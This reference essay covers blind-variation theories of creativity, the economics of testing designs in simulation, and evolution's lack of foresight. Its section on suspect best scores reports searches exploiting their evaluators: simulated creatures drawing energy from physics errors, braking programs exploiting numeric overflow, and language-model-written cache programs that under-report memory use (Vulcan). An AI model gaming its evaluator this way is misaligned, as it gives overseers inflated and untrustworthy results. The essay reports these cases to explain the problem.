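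Only the top row separates the two, so the dispute is really about coupling.

### Guided guesses

Kronfeldner's main example is the German chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. According to a famous story, the idea came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. By then he had spent years studying the structure of carbon compounds, and he knew what benzene was made of and how it behaved. This knowledge made some structures likely to occur to him and kept others from occurring to him at all. Because he then used the same knowledge to judge the ring, variation and selection were coupled.

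The coupling was only partial, because if Kekulé's knowledge had already given him the answer, he would have had nothing to discover. Kronfeldner grants that coincidences also contribute to new ideas, and that people sometimes have to revise what they know before they can have a good idea.

Nobody knows exactly what Kekulé was thinking, so Kronfeldner adds evidence from psychology. Experts usually solve problems better than novices, and case studies suggest that people study a field for about ten years before they achieve anything major in it. This is weak evidence of guidance, because experts might have the same ideas as novices and reject the bad ones faster. Studies of association are more useful, since they concern which ideas come up. When someone thinks of one concept, related ones become easier to recall, and how that person's knowledge is organised determines which ones. Earlier learning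 therefore tends to influence which ideas come up even when the mind wanders.

Accidental discoveries look like exceptions. Alexander Fleming was not looking for penicillin when a mould contaminated one of his dishes. Kronfeldner answers that prior knowledge can make a scientist more likely to notice that such a thing is useful, so the hypothesis is still guided. This answer holds only if recognising the mould's value counts as producing the idea rather than selecting it. Otherwise, the mould arrived blindly and Fleming applied his knowledge afterwards.

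An idea can also be guided by beliefs that don't help it succeed. An astrologer uses the same doctrine to make predictions and to judge them, but this doesn't make them more likely to come true. Kekulé's knowledge led him towards the real structure of benzene only because enough of it was correct. Likewise, it is not enough for a bridge designer's ideas to be coupled to the designer's own standards. Those standards also have to match what the river and the traffic will do to the bridge.

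### Can guided thinking still be Darwinian?

Most defenders of blind variation accept that knowledge guides people's ideas. Popper had admitted this by 1974. They argue that the analogy with evolution still holds, and Kronfeldner examines three ways of arguing this.

Popper and Campbell relied on what Kronfeldner calls selectionist compatibility. On this view, a process is Darwinian as long as it cannot guarantee success and so needs selection to remove its errors. Human thinking meets this condition, since even good chemists have bad ideas. Kronfeldner accepts the argument but finds it trivial, because it shows only that people lack perfect foresight, which no psychologist denies. It doesn't explain how people come up with ideas, and is equally compatible with analogy, memory and blind shuffling.

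Edward Stein and Peter Lipton argued in 1989 that evolution is biased too, a defence that Kronfeldner calls bias compatibility. Once an animal has half a wing, its descendants may develop a full wing but are very unlikely to grow an arm in the same place. Earlier selection narrows what can appear next, and Stein and Lipton thought a scientist's knowledge narrows the next guess in the same way.

Kronfeldner replies that Stein and Lipton confuse a constraint left by past selection with a coupling between variation and present selection. A half-wing limits which bodies can develop, but it does not make mutations that suit today's environment more frequent. In her example of a giraffe and a tree, the tree helps to determine which giraffes do well, but it is not a product of earlier giraffes. A chemist's knowledge is a product of earlier ideas, and the chemist uses it both to produce the next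 idea and to judge it. Kronfeldner seems right about how the two processes work, but Stein and Lipton may still be right that the guidance came from earlier trial and error, as the locksmith's skill may have.

The remaining defence, hidden chaos compatibility, holds that the blind process is unconscious. Poincaré suggested in 1908 that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly and that only promising combinations reach consciousness. Simonton built a theory on this suggestion in 1988, but Kronfeldner objects that there is no good evidence for it. If the mind went on shuffling ideas during a break from a problem, a longer break should make a sudden insight more likely. Colleen Seifert and colleagues reported in 1995 that a longer break alone did not. Insight became considerably more likely when people had first got stuck and then came across a helpful clue during the break.

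Simonton had also used the careers of creative people as evidence. In his data, the proportion of their works that succeeded stayed about the same from youth to old age, which suggested that experience did not improve their guesses. Kronfeldner replied that finished works are too indirect a guide to the thoughts behind them. Simonton now largely agrees, because a finished work contains many ideas that have already survived selection. He no longer treats the career pattern as a direct test of the theory.

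### A definition of creativity

In his 2022 paper, Simonton defends Campbell's theory without relying on the analogy with Darwin. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1, all from the point of view of the person who has it. The probability that the idea comes up at the start is p. How useful it finally proves is u, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand is v. (These are not Sober's u and v, which were mutation rates.) An idea's creativity c and its sightedness s are then:

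c = (1 − p)u(1 − v)

s = puv

In the first formula, an idea's creativity is the product of its originality, usefulness and surprise, so an idea that scores zero on any of them is not creative at all. In the second, an idea is fully sighted if it comes up at once, works, and was already known to work. Simonton defines blindness separately, as a low value of v.

An idea might be unlikely to come up (p = 0.1), work well (u = 0.9) and be backed by an informed hunch (v = 0.5). Its creativity is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. When a mathematician applies the quadratic formula, p = u = v = 1, so the idea has full sightedness and no creativity. Archimedes' idea in the bath, if the story is true, had p = v = 0 and u = 1, which gives it full creativity and no sightedness.

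Simonton also uses the formulas to answer Kronfeldner, who treats blindness as all or nothing. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, so in his view it is partly blind and partly guided. In his real example, James Watson was trying to work out how DNA's four bases fit together and knew that one of four combinations had to be right, so v was about 0.25 for each. Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases, would have made the search far more sighted, but Simonton says Watson did not use them.

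Highly creative ideas must be blind under these formulas. Since (1 − p)u can never exceed 1, creativity c can never exceed 1 − v, so any idea with creativity above 0.8 must have v below 0.2. This conclusion needs no experiment, because surprise is part of the definition of creativity. Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology, and that anyone who rejects the three-part definition can reject the theory too. He points out that he did not invent the definition to suit himself. The US Patent Office also requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious.

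Even a fair definition does not answer Kronfeldner, because v measures how much a person knew about an idea's merits, whereas coupling concerns why the idea came up. If the earlier idea with p = 0.1 had ninety worthless alternatives, each with a probability of 0.01, it was ten times as likely as any of them. If that was because the person understood the problem, the variation was strongly guided, yet the formula still gives a sightedness of only 0.045. Simonton has shown only that creative ideas are unjustified, which Kronfeldner had already granted.

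The theory makes some predictions that aren't true by definition. If people don't know which ideas will work, they should usually need many attempts, later attempts should not be steadily better than earlier ones, and people should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Simonton finds that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both many attempts and returns to earlier ideas. He says that the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if a large sample of well-documented cases showed that highly creative people usually get their best idea first. Such a sample would test the theory better than Picasso's sketches do, because the sketches again leave out whatever his knowledge of painting excluded before he drew anything.

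### Partial sight

If ideas are partly guided, something must guide them before anyone knows the answer. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, proposes that the brain does this by prediction, drawing on research on movement. When you reach for a cup of coffee, your brain predicts what the movement will feel like. Because the goal is known, it also works backwards from the cup in your hand to the commands that would get it there. Someone with an unsolved problem has no known goal, but can guess what a solution would look like and work backwards from that. The guess can be wrong in many ways and still be better than no guess. For example, an engineer who has never bridged a particular river might suspect that the answer includes a pier in the shallows, and sketch only bridges that have one.

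Dietrich places processes of change on a scale of sightedness from 0 to 100 per cent. Biological evolution is at 0, because genes have no access to information about which traits the environment will select for. Learning is at 100, because the answer already exists and the learner can be corrected against it, as when a child learns its parents' language. Human creativity falls in between, at a point that depends on the problem. Dietrich illustrates the ends of the scale with two climbers. The leader on a new route has to find the way by trial and error, while the second climber follows a rope from above.

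The top of this scale is doubtful. A rat that learns by trial and error to press a lever has nothing like a rope to follow. Dietrich allows that learners who cannot get at the answer must generate and test, but then sightedness depends on the information a learner can reach rather than on learning itself. He also mixes guidance with testing when he compares prediction to a flare that lights up a mountain range and lets a traveller rule out that direction without walking there. A traveller who considers the direction and rejects it has tested it in simulation. Guidance, strictly speaking, would make the traveller less likely to think of that direction at all.

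Dietrich holds that human projects differ in sightedness only by degree, but he calls the difference between brains and genes "qualitative" because brains, unlike genes, can run predictions that give them some sight of what will work. He still prefers to describe culture as a Darwinian system with a little sight added, since evolution produced the brains that do the predicting. He presents this as a choice between lumping, which treats human creativity as an improved version of evolution, and splitting, which treats it as a second system.

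### Small random changes

Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, use computational models to defend blind variation. They suggest that people improve their theories by making small random changes to what they already believe and keeping the changes that help. By "random" they mean that a change comes from outside the process that uses it and that this process cannot predict it, not that all changes are equally likely.

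Their main example is a puzzle about "magic eggs" that change the length of any stick they touch. The hidden rule is to multiply the number of segments in the stick by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots. A program that assembled whole rules at random from a short list of operations would have a 1 in 31,104 chance of producing this one on each attempt, so it would need about 21,600 attempts for an even chance of finding it. But a learner whose rule is correct except that it adds the spots instead of subtracting them is only one change away. In the simplest models, the program alters one part of its current rule, compares the old and new versions for simplicity and fit with the evidence, and usually keeps the better one. It sometimes accepts a worse rule, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

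A richer version also saves useful pieces of old rules and builds new rules from them. In an earlier experiment, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley showed people six examples of the eggs in two batches. One group saw the eggs without spots first, so they could work out the effect of the stripes. Almost half of this group then found the whole rule. The other group saw the same batches in the opposite order, and none of them found exactly the right rule. When predicting what new eggs would do, the first group was right 45 per cent of the time and the second 22 per cent.

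The experiment is good evidence that what people have already worked out affects which ideas they can reach next. It is weaker evidence that they reach those ideas by random changes, since someone who reasoned deliberately from the easy cases would benefit from the same order. Bramley and colleagues add that their model reproduces many of the mistaken rules people proposed. That supports the idea of saved pieces but does not show how people choose among them.

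In the simplest models, fitting the present evidence doesn't make a change more likely to be proposed. The evidence only affects which changes the program then selects to keep, so the variation is undirected in the biologists' sense. Saved pieces make the program more likely to propose a rule that contains them, and also more likely to keep it, because a rule built from ready-made parts counts as simpler. This resembles the coupling that Kronfeldner found in Kekulé's case. Bramley and colleagues accept that earlier learning guides people in familiar territory, and they credit a watchmaker's new design to expertise and perseverance as well as luck. They claim only that people lack this foresight when an idea is really new.

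### A scale with a zero

In the accounts of Simonton and of Bramley and colleagues, ideas and mutations differ in degree. For Simonton, blindness varies continuously with v. In the models of Bramley and colleagues, knowledge brings the search closer to an answer, but the last step is still a random change, as in evolution. Kronfeldner also thinks that guidance comes in degrees, but she treats its complete absence as a separate case. Dietrich also treats it as separate when he compares genes with brains.

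If the standard view of mutation is right, an organism's needs don't influence which mutations it gets. When a person works on a problem, what they know about it affects which ideas they come up with. The two processes then differ in kind, because knowledge of the problem influences one and nothing comparable influences the other, even if that influence is weak. How much the person's knowledge contributes is a matter of degree, and it may contribute almost nothing when the problem is wholly unfamiliar.

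## What does testing in simulation change, and when does it pay?

An idea has to be tested, however it arises. The savings from simulating it first depend on the resources each test uses and on how well the simulator separates good candidates from bad ones. A small model of resource use makes this relationship exact. The model is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result.

### A cost model

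Suppose a workshop is looking for propeller shapes that work. A fraction q of its candidates work, and building and testing each candidate costs b. On average the workshop builds 1/q propellers for each one that works, so direct testing costs b/q per success.

Now give the workshop a simulator that costs a per run. A share s of the good propellers pass in simulation, and so does a share f of the bad ones. The workshop builds only those that pass. A candidate is both good and passed with probability qs, so each success takes 1/(qs) simulated tests. For every good propeller that passes, (1 − q)f/(qs) bad ones pass too, and the workshop has to build those as well. The cost per success is then:

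a/(qs) + b(1 + (1 − q)f/(qs))

This is less than b/q whenever:

a/b < (1 − q)(s − f)

If good and bad propellers pass the simulation equally often, s − f is zero and simulating wastes money at any price. If nearly all candidates work, 1 − q is close to zero and there are few failures to avoid.

Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good (q = 0.001), nine in ten good ones pass (s = 0.9), and a simulated test uses 1 unit of resources while a real one uses 1,000. The result depends heavily on f.

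| | Simulated tests per success | Real tests per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Simulating first, f = 0.01 | 1,111 | 12.1 | about 13,200 |
| Simulating first, f = 0.5 | 1,111 | 556 | about 557,000 |

Even the poor simulator in the bottom row nearly halves the cost, because it removes half the failures. With the good simulator, real tests account for about 12,100 of the total cost of 13,200. Making that simulator free would therefore save only 8 per cent, whereas halving f to 0.005 would reduce the cost to about 7,700.

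Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery, where laboratory tests and sick animals stand in for patients. In their model, when good drugs are rare, raising the correlation between a test's results and a drug's eventual performance by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. If the correlation is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps. In one example, where a tenth of the candidates are good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened, while three successive tests, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70.

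Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and test far more molecules. They suggest that the models that best predicted how drugs would work in patients led to good treatments and then were no longer needed, which left researchers with worse models. Their calculations show that this could explain the decline, but not that it did.

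### What the formula assumes

In the workshop, new candidates are easy to generate, so when a good propeller fails in simulation, someone can think of another. Missing a good candidate matters more when the supply is limited. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* used results from Eve, a robot that screens compounds, on a library of 14,400. Because such a library is limited, the paper counts missed hits separately when calculating the benefit, which is the money saved on compounds that Eve need not screen, minus the cost of missed hits and the cost of the rounds of prediction.

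The formula also treats candidates as independent. But a designer can often see why a propeller broke, so the next one has a better chance than q and direct testing costs less than b/q. The formula also assumes that the real test is decisive, although a propeller that passes in calm water may still fail in a storm.

Building the simulator costs something too. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Wentworth calls a map a capital investment. Measuring a few streets may be quicker than surveying a whole town for someone who needs one route once, but everybody can use a street map to plan routes for years. The workshop's good simulator saves about 987,000 per success, so if it cost 10 million to build, it would pay for itself with the eleventh success. The poor one, at the same price, would need 23 successes. One of Wentworth's readers added that a map helps only with questions its maker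 more or less foresaw. For example, a list of the weights of a pile of rocks doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

Testing in simulation can also save time, as it does for breeders of dairy bulls. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to wait for his daughters to give milk before judging him. Since 2009 American breeders have had official predictions based on DNA, and they now use many bulls before any daughter has been milked. Mating and mutation work as before, but a statistical model lets breeders skip most of the wait. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the yearly gain in bulls' "net merit", an index of economic value, rose from $40 in 2005–2009 to $85 afterwards, mainly because the time between generations halved. The gain had already risen from $13 in 2000–2004, before the predictions were available.

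The predictions are somewhat less accurate than records of a bull's daughters, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. They were still the better test, because they were fairly accurate and saved about three years in every generation of sires. One side effect was more inbreeding, which the same paper puts at an average of 0.12 in 2011 and 0.15 in 2016. The predictions also become less accurate over time, because each generation reshuffles its chromosomes and gradually separates the DNA markers from the genes they indicated. Breeders therefore need a steady supply of records from real cows.

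### When a failure ends the search

The price b treats a failed test as a bill that the searcher can pay before trying again. For an animal choosing where to cross a river, a failed test may be the last one. Suppose each real failure kills the searcher with probability d. The chance of succeeding before dying is then:

q/(q + (1 − q)d)

With q = 0.001 and d = 0.01, a searcher who tests every candidate for real has a 9 per cent chance of surviving to a success. The good simulator raises the share of really tested candidates that work from one in a thousand to about one in twelve, which raises the chance of surviving to a success to 90 per cent. The poor simulator raises that chance only to 15 per cent, even though it nearly halves the cost of the search.

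If an act cannot be repeated, d = 1, and the chance of success is 0.1 per cent without the simulator and about 8 per cent with the good one. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls a process that gets only one attempt a control process. His standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns remain. In a selection process, only the final choice counts. Demski says the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it, as in the chess program. The controller searches a model of its surroundings for a good action and then performs it. This allows many reversible trials before the one irreversible act, though the accuracy of the model limits how good the search can be.

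The resources needed for testing partly explain the difference between selection and control. If testing took no resources, a searcher could check every option and take the best. As the resources needed for each test approach infinity, the searcher is left with one attempt and needs a good guess. Demski doubts that this captures the whole distinction, even though it makes selection and control look like ends of a single scale. A thermostat with perfect information about the temperature still doesn't search through anything.

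Evolution fits Demski's scheme awkwardly. He counts it as selection, yet it runs "live", since every organism has to cope with the world while the search goes on. A mutation that kills a wolf is only one failed trial among many for a population of ten thousand. The search continues when most of its candidates die, so natural selection can do without simulation where a single animal could not.

### Designs that work only when finished

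A designer can keep working on something that would collapse if anyone built it at that point, such as half an arch drawn on paper. In Jacob's example of the evolution of the lung, by contrast, the fish at every stage had to be able to breathe.

Suppose a new design needs two changes, each of which appears in one new candidate in a thousand, and either change alone is fatal. If every candidate with only one change is lost, both changes have to appear together, which happens once in a million candidates. A searcher that can keep the version with the first change and vary it needs only about 2,000 candidates in total.

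The smaller figure assumes that the searcher knows which failure to keep. If all thousand possible first changes fail and the searcher can't tell which one is right, they have to try second changes on every failure, which brings the total back to about a million. Simulation by itself doesn't help with this. A program that scores walking robots in a simulator and breeds only from the best walkers discards a promising failure just as natural selection would. The designer of the arch does better because a drawing shows that the arch lacks only its top stone, which is more than the designer would learn from seeing it fall.

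Another way is to stop requiring each step to be an improvement. Lehman and colleagues describe how Kenneth Stanley bred a picture of a car on Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the parents of the next batch. He was working from a picture that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later, he had the car. Someone trying to breed a car by keeping only the most car-like pictures would have had no reason to keep the alien. This gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, an algorithm that keeps the candidates that differ most from the others.

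Designers can build on failures even without simulation, because the record of a design survives the object built from it. A boatbuilder whose boat sinks on its first outing still has the drawings and can start from them next year. A genome, by contrast, is inside the organism and is lost if the organism dies before breeding, unless relatives carry the same genes. Simulation makes the failed step less expensive and puts nobody at risk. Demski makes a similar point about training a neural network, which can get much worse for a while before it gets better. That is acceptable in private, but few people would do it on a website that customers are using.

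### Why the best score is suspect

A simulated score combines a candidate's real merit with the simulator's error, so the candidate with the highest score tends to have both real merit and an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option tends to be overestimated even when every estimate is right on average. In their example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With a hundred such options it would be about 2.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design wings using a quick approximate predictor, notes that the gap between estimated and true value grows with the number of candidates screened and the variance of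 the errors.

If the errors are all of this ordinary kind, the winner will be disappointing but is still the best bet. The problem is worse when a few candidates have enormous errors, because a long search is likely to find those candidates. Lehman and colleagues collected several cases from researchers who used simulators because they run much faster than real time and so allow many more generations.

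In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and selected those that swam fastest. His simulator calculated movement in small steps, with a method that was accurate enough for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved very quickly. Creatures soon evolved that twitched small body parts at high speed. The errors gave them free energy, which drove them through the water faster than any real animal of that build could swim.

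In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced programs with nearly perfect scores almost at once. These programs braked with a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot.

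William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their model of the forces between atoms was well tested, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

More recent searches have the same problem. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote programs to manage a computer's cache, and an evaluator scored them by replaying recorded traffic. After fifty rounds, the best appeared to beat a standard method by 3 to 5.1 per cent, partly because they under-reported their memory use. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which uses a similar loop on open mathematical problems, tells readers to write an "unhackable evaluator" by hand before starting.

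These cases show why one number for f can mislead. Feldt's simulator might have been right about almost every braking program that a person would write or a computer would assemble at random, but it was wrong about nearly every program that won the search. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example, in which a model passes the usual checks for accuracy and still recommends a worthless option. The true outcome peaks below the maximum setting and falls to zero at the maximum, which the model recommends. If the true peak is at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts 95 per cent of the best possible result, but the user gets nothing.

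Chemists looking for drugs use docking programs to estimate how well each molecule in a library would fit a protein. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that scores kept improving as the library grew, but that the top ranks increasingly filled with molecules that scored well because of flaws in the scoring. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, over 98 per cent of the top hundred had the wrong chemical form. If one molecule in 100,000 is such an artefact, a library of a million contains ten and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If the artefacts outrank all other molecules, a laboratory that makes and tests only the top hundred wastes a tenth of its tests with the small library and all of them with the large one.

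Lyu and colleagues suggest picking some molecules from further down the list, since in a large library even the millionth may score nearly as well as the first. In their calculations for large libraries, spreading a hundred picks over the top million cut the share that were artefacts from 100 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. The errors are therefore a reason to change how molecules are picked rather than to search fewer of them. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites evidence that larger libraries give more and stronger hits when chemists physically test the molecules.

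Real tests reward luck too. A wolf may leave many pups because it happened to live where the deer were. Breeders allow for this with the equation R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, R is how far their offspring do, and h² is the share of the advantage that is heritable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the same equation describes the overstated gains of a program that keeps whichever of its own modifications scores best. But the wolf's pups don't inherit its luck, and their own survival and breeding test them again. A bug in a simulator, by contrast, is present on every run, so the descendants of a simulated creature that exploits it benefit again, and selection makes them better at exploiting it.

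People searching in simulation therefore need to check their results against reality from time to time, as the cattle breeders do. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a fast inner process that may be misguided and a slow outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, that keeps it in check. A single outer test at the end can reject a bad design, but by then the whole search may have been optimizing for the simulator's errors.

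### Savings and reach

Making the search cheaper does not by itself make any new design attainable, since the workshop could have built every propeller that passed its simulator without simulating it first. But it can affect who finds a good one. With a budget of 50,000, the workshop has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a good propeller by direct testing, and can expect to find nearly four if it simulates first. A richer competitor could find as many without simulating, by building thousands. More money does not help in the same way when the searcher has only one attempt, or cannot survive the failures that come before a success. In those cases, simulation can make it possible to find a design that direct testing would almost certainly never reach.

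Simulation can also make some designs impossible to find. The share s is an average, and it may be zero for some kinds of candidate because the simulator leaves out whatever makes them work. Adrian Thompson's experiment, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, used a real chip whose connections a program could rearrange. He selected circuits for telling a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations one did it perfectly. When he disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. Those parts had affected the rest through some subtle electromagnetic effect that a human designer would not have considered and a simulator of the circuit diagram would have left out. But the circuit worked only at the temperature of Thompson's laboratory and relied on quirks of that one chip, because he had tested it only under those conditions.

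## Can evolution look ahead?

Engineers with a simulator can learn something about a propeller before anyone builds it. On the usual account, natural selection has no equivalent. A gene spreads because of what it does for the organisms that carry it now, regardless of any use it might have later. But some biologists and computer scientists argue that evolution can do part of what foresight does.

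### The price of having no foresight

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, put numbers on how slow this makes evolution. Suppose carriers of a new gene have on average 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, in a population of size N. Then:

chance that the gene spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

generations it needs, if it does spread ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

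A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, has a 6 per cent chance of spreading. Otherwise it is lost by chance, usually in the first few generations, while only a handful of animals carry it. If it does spread, it needs about 768 generations to take over a population of 100,000.

A lost mutation has to arise again before it can spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, a particular error occurs about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that spreads is nearly 1,700 generations.

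Adaptations with several parts take longer still. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage to animals that also have gene A and does nothing for the rest. When 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, so its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once every animal has A, the chance is 10 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that A must spread, over a thousand generations or so, before B can begin to spread.

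The companion post *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007) uses the same sequence to explain machinery that breaks when it loses any one part. A is useful alone, B needs A, and then a new version of A needs B. For example, DNA and ribosomes are useless without each other, because ribosomes make proteins from the instructions in DNA. RNA almost certainly came first. It can store information and drive chemical reactions, though it does both poorly.

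Unlike evolution, a programmer can write a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can make one part to fit another that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon saying that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years.

### Checking the arithmetic

The first formula goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927. Let p be the chance that a new mutation's line of descent survives. The line dies out only if the line of every child who inherits the mutation dies out. If the number of such children follows the usual bell-like distribution for rare events (the Poisson distribution) with a mean of 1 + s, then:

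1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

The solution is close to 2s for small s. For s = 0.03 it is 5.8 per cent, so Yudkowsky's 6 per cent is about right. The figure of 768 generations is somewhat too high, because mutations that survive their first generations have usually spread quickly at first by chance. Allowing for that gives about 620 generations.

Both formulas ignore some effects of genetic drift, the random rise and fall of genes from one generation to the next. Drift is stronger when a few animals do most of the breeding. If a population drifts as much as an ideal one a tenth of its size, the 6 per cent chance falls to 0.6 per cent. For very small advantages, 2s gives too low a chance. In a population of 1,000 animals, a mutation with no effect has a 0.05 per cent chance of taking over by luck, since it starts as one of 2,000 copies. A mutation with an advantage of 0.01 per cent has a chance of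 about 0.06 per cent by Motoo Kimura's standard formula, three times what 2s gives. Yudkowsky's statement that population size does not matter holds only when selection is strong enough to outweigh drift.

Large populations shorten the wait for new mutations. In a culture of ten billion bacteria, with one error per ten billion letters copied, every possible single-letter change occurs about once a generation. Many adaptations start from variants that are already common enough to escape early loss, so they don't have to wait for a new mutation.

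The figure for gene B needs the largest correction, because it was calculated as if A stayed at 1 per cent, when A is spreading. Suppose A has a 3 per cent advantage and B appears when A has reached 1 per cent, in a sexual species where carriers of B are as likely as any other animal to have A. B then has to survive by luck for about 150 generations, until half the population has A. Extending Haldane's argument to an advantage that grows as A spreads gives B a chance of about 1.5 per cent, fifteen times Yudkowsky's figure.

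This calculation relies on recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring. Recombination can bring A and B together when they first appear in different animals. In bacteria that only divide, a line with A and a line with B would compete instead. Recombination can also separate two genes that work only as a pair.

These corrections change the speed of evolution, in one case by more than a factor of ten. But the fact that A is on its way still does not make B more likely to appear, and A does not spread faster because B would later make it more valuable. Yudkowsky is right about this part of the argument, which concerns foresight.

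### Evolution as a kind of learning

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry draw on learning theory to argue that evolution can do something like generalising from past examples. A program that learns to recognise handwriting adjusts itself only in response to past examples, yet it can read words it has never seen because it has learned regularities they share with the old ones. In evolution, selection changes how an embryo develops as well as the finished animal, and development affects which variants later mutations produce. Watson and Szathmáry extend the idea to ecosystems and to separate organisms joining to form a larger one, but the mechanism is clearest for development.

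*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes this mechanism for two traits. If selection repeatedly favours long forelegs together with long hind legs, it also favours genes that make the two grow together. A later mutation that lengthens one pair will then tend to lengthen the other. If selection usually favours one trait while working against the other, the opposite link evolves. A similar rule strengthened the connection between Bell and Drool in Godfrey-Smith's three-neuron circuit.

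Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether such links could help a population in environments it had never encountered. Each simulated organism had a starting pattern of gene activity and a network through which its genes turned one another up or down. The network converted the starting pattern into an adult, which the paper draws as an insect with or without antennae, forewings, hind wings and a tail. Eight combinations of these parts served as targets, each the ideal body for one environment.

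Selection used only three of the eight as targets. The target changed every 20,000 generations over a run of nine million generations, and a mutant replaced its predecessor only if it was fitter in the current environment. Kouvaris and colleagues then gave the evolved network 5,000 random starting patterns and recorded which adults developed.

Without further conditions, the networks mostly produced the three bodies that selection had favoured, and rarely any of the other five. Early in the run they got better at producing all eight bodies, but later they fitted the three past targets more closely and the unseen ones less well. In machine learning this is called overfitting, and a standard remedy is to penalise complexity. When Kouvaris and colleagues subtracted a little fitness for every regulatory link, the networks lost the links that only reflected accidents of the three targets. They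 then produced all eight bodies, including the five that had never been selected.

The results also depended on how often the target changed. When it switched every two generations, the population settled on a single compromise body that matched none of the targets. When it switched only after four million generations, the network learned the first target and little else. If the penalty for links was too high, the network learned nothing.

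The simulation did not reward organisms for being able to evolve later. A mutant with fewer links had an immediate advantage because the simulation penalized links, and its descendants happened to be better prepared for new targets. With their networks held fixed, these descendants also reached those targets in fewer generations. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008), an earlier study of logic circuits and RNA molecules, likewise found faster adaptation to new goals when past goals had combined the same subgoals in different ways.

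These results show that evolution can favour useful variation without seeing the future, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. In both studies the new tasks rearranged parts of the old ones, and Kouvaris and colleagues chose the penalty for links after trying a range of values. Having learned which wings go with which tails would not help a population that needed a new part, such as a sixth leg.

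### How learning can guide evolution

An animal's learning can also influence evolution, even if its offspring inherit none of what it learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested this in 1896, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave a simple demonstration in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Their organisms had a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement was any use. With two settings for each connection, there are 2^20 arrangements, or about a million. An organism with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none, so selection couldn't favor organisms that were closer to the right arrangement. Even if the right arrangement turned up by chance, mating would usually break it up.

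Hinton and Nowlan then let each of the 20 genes specify "connected", "not connected" or a question mark, which left the connection open. The organism tried random settings for its question marks up to 1,000 times during its life, and stopped if it recognised the right arrangement. With n trials left over, its fitness was 1 + 19n/1,000, so an organism that never succeeded scored 1 and one born with the right arrangement scored 20.

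The first generation had 1,000 organisms. On average, half their genes were question marks, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed, and only about three of the thousand had none. Those few had a chance of learning the answer, and replacing a question mark with a correct gene halved the average number of trials they needed. An organism with ten question marks needed about a thousand trials on average, and one with nine needed about five hundred. Learning therefore let selection favor organisms that were only partly correct at birth, whereas without it only an organism born with every gene correct would have had an advantage.

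Within 50 generations, wrong genes had almost disappeared and correct ones had become much more common. Many question marks remained because learning had become so quick that replacing them would have added little fitness. An organism with five question marks needs about 32 trials, which gives it a fitness of 19.4. Having all 20 connections correct from birth would improve that by only 3 per cent.

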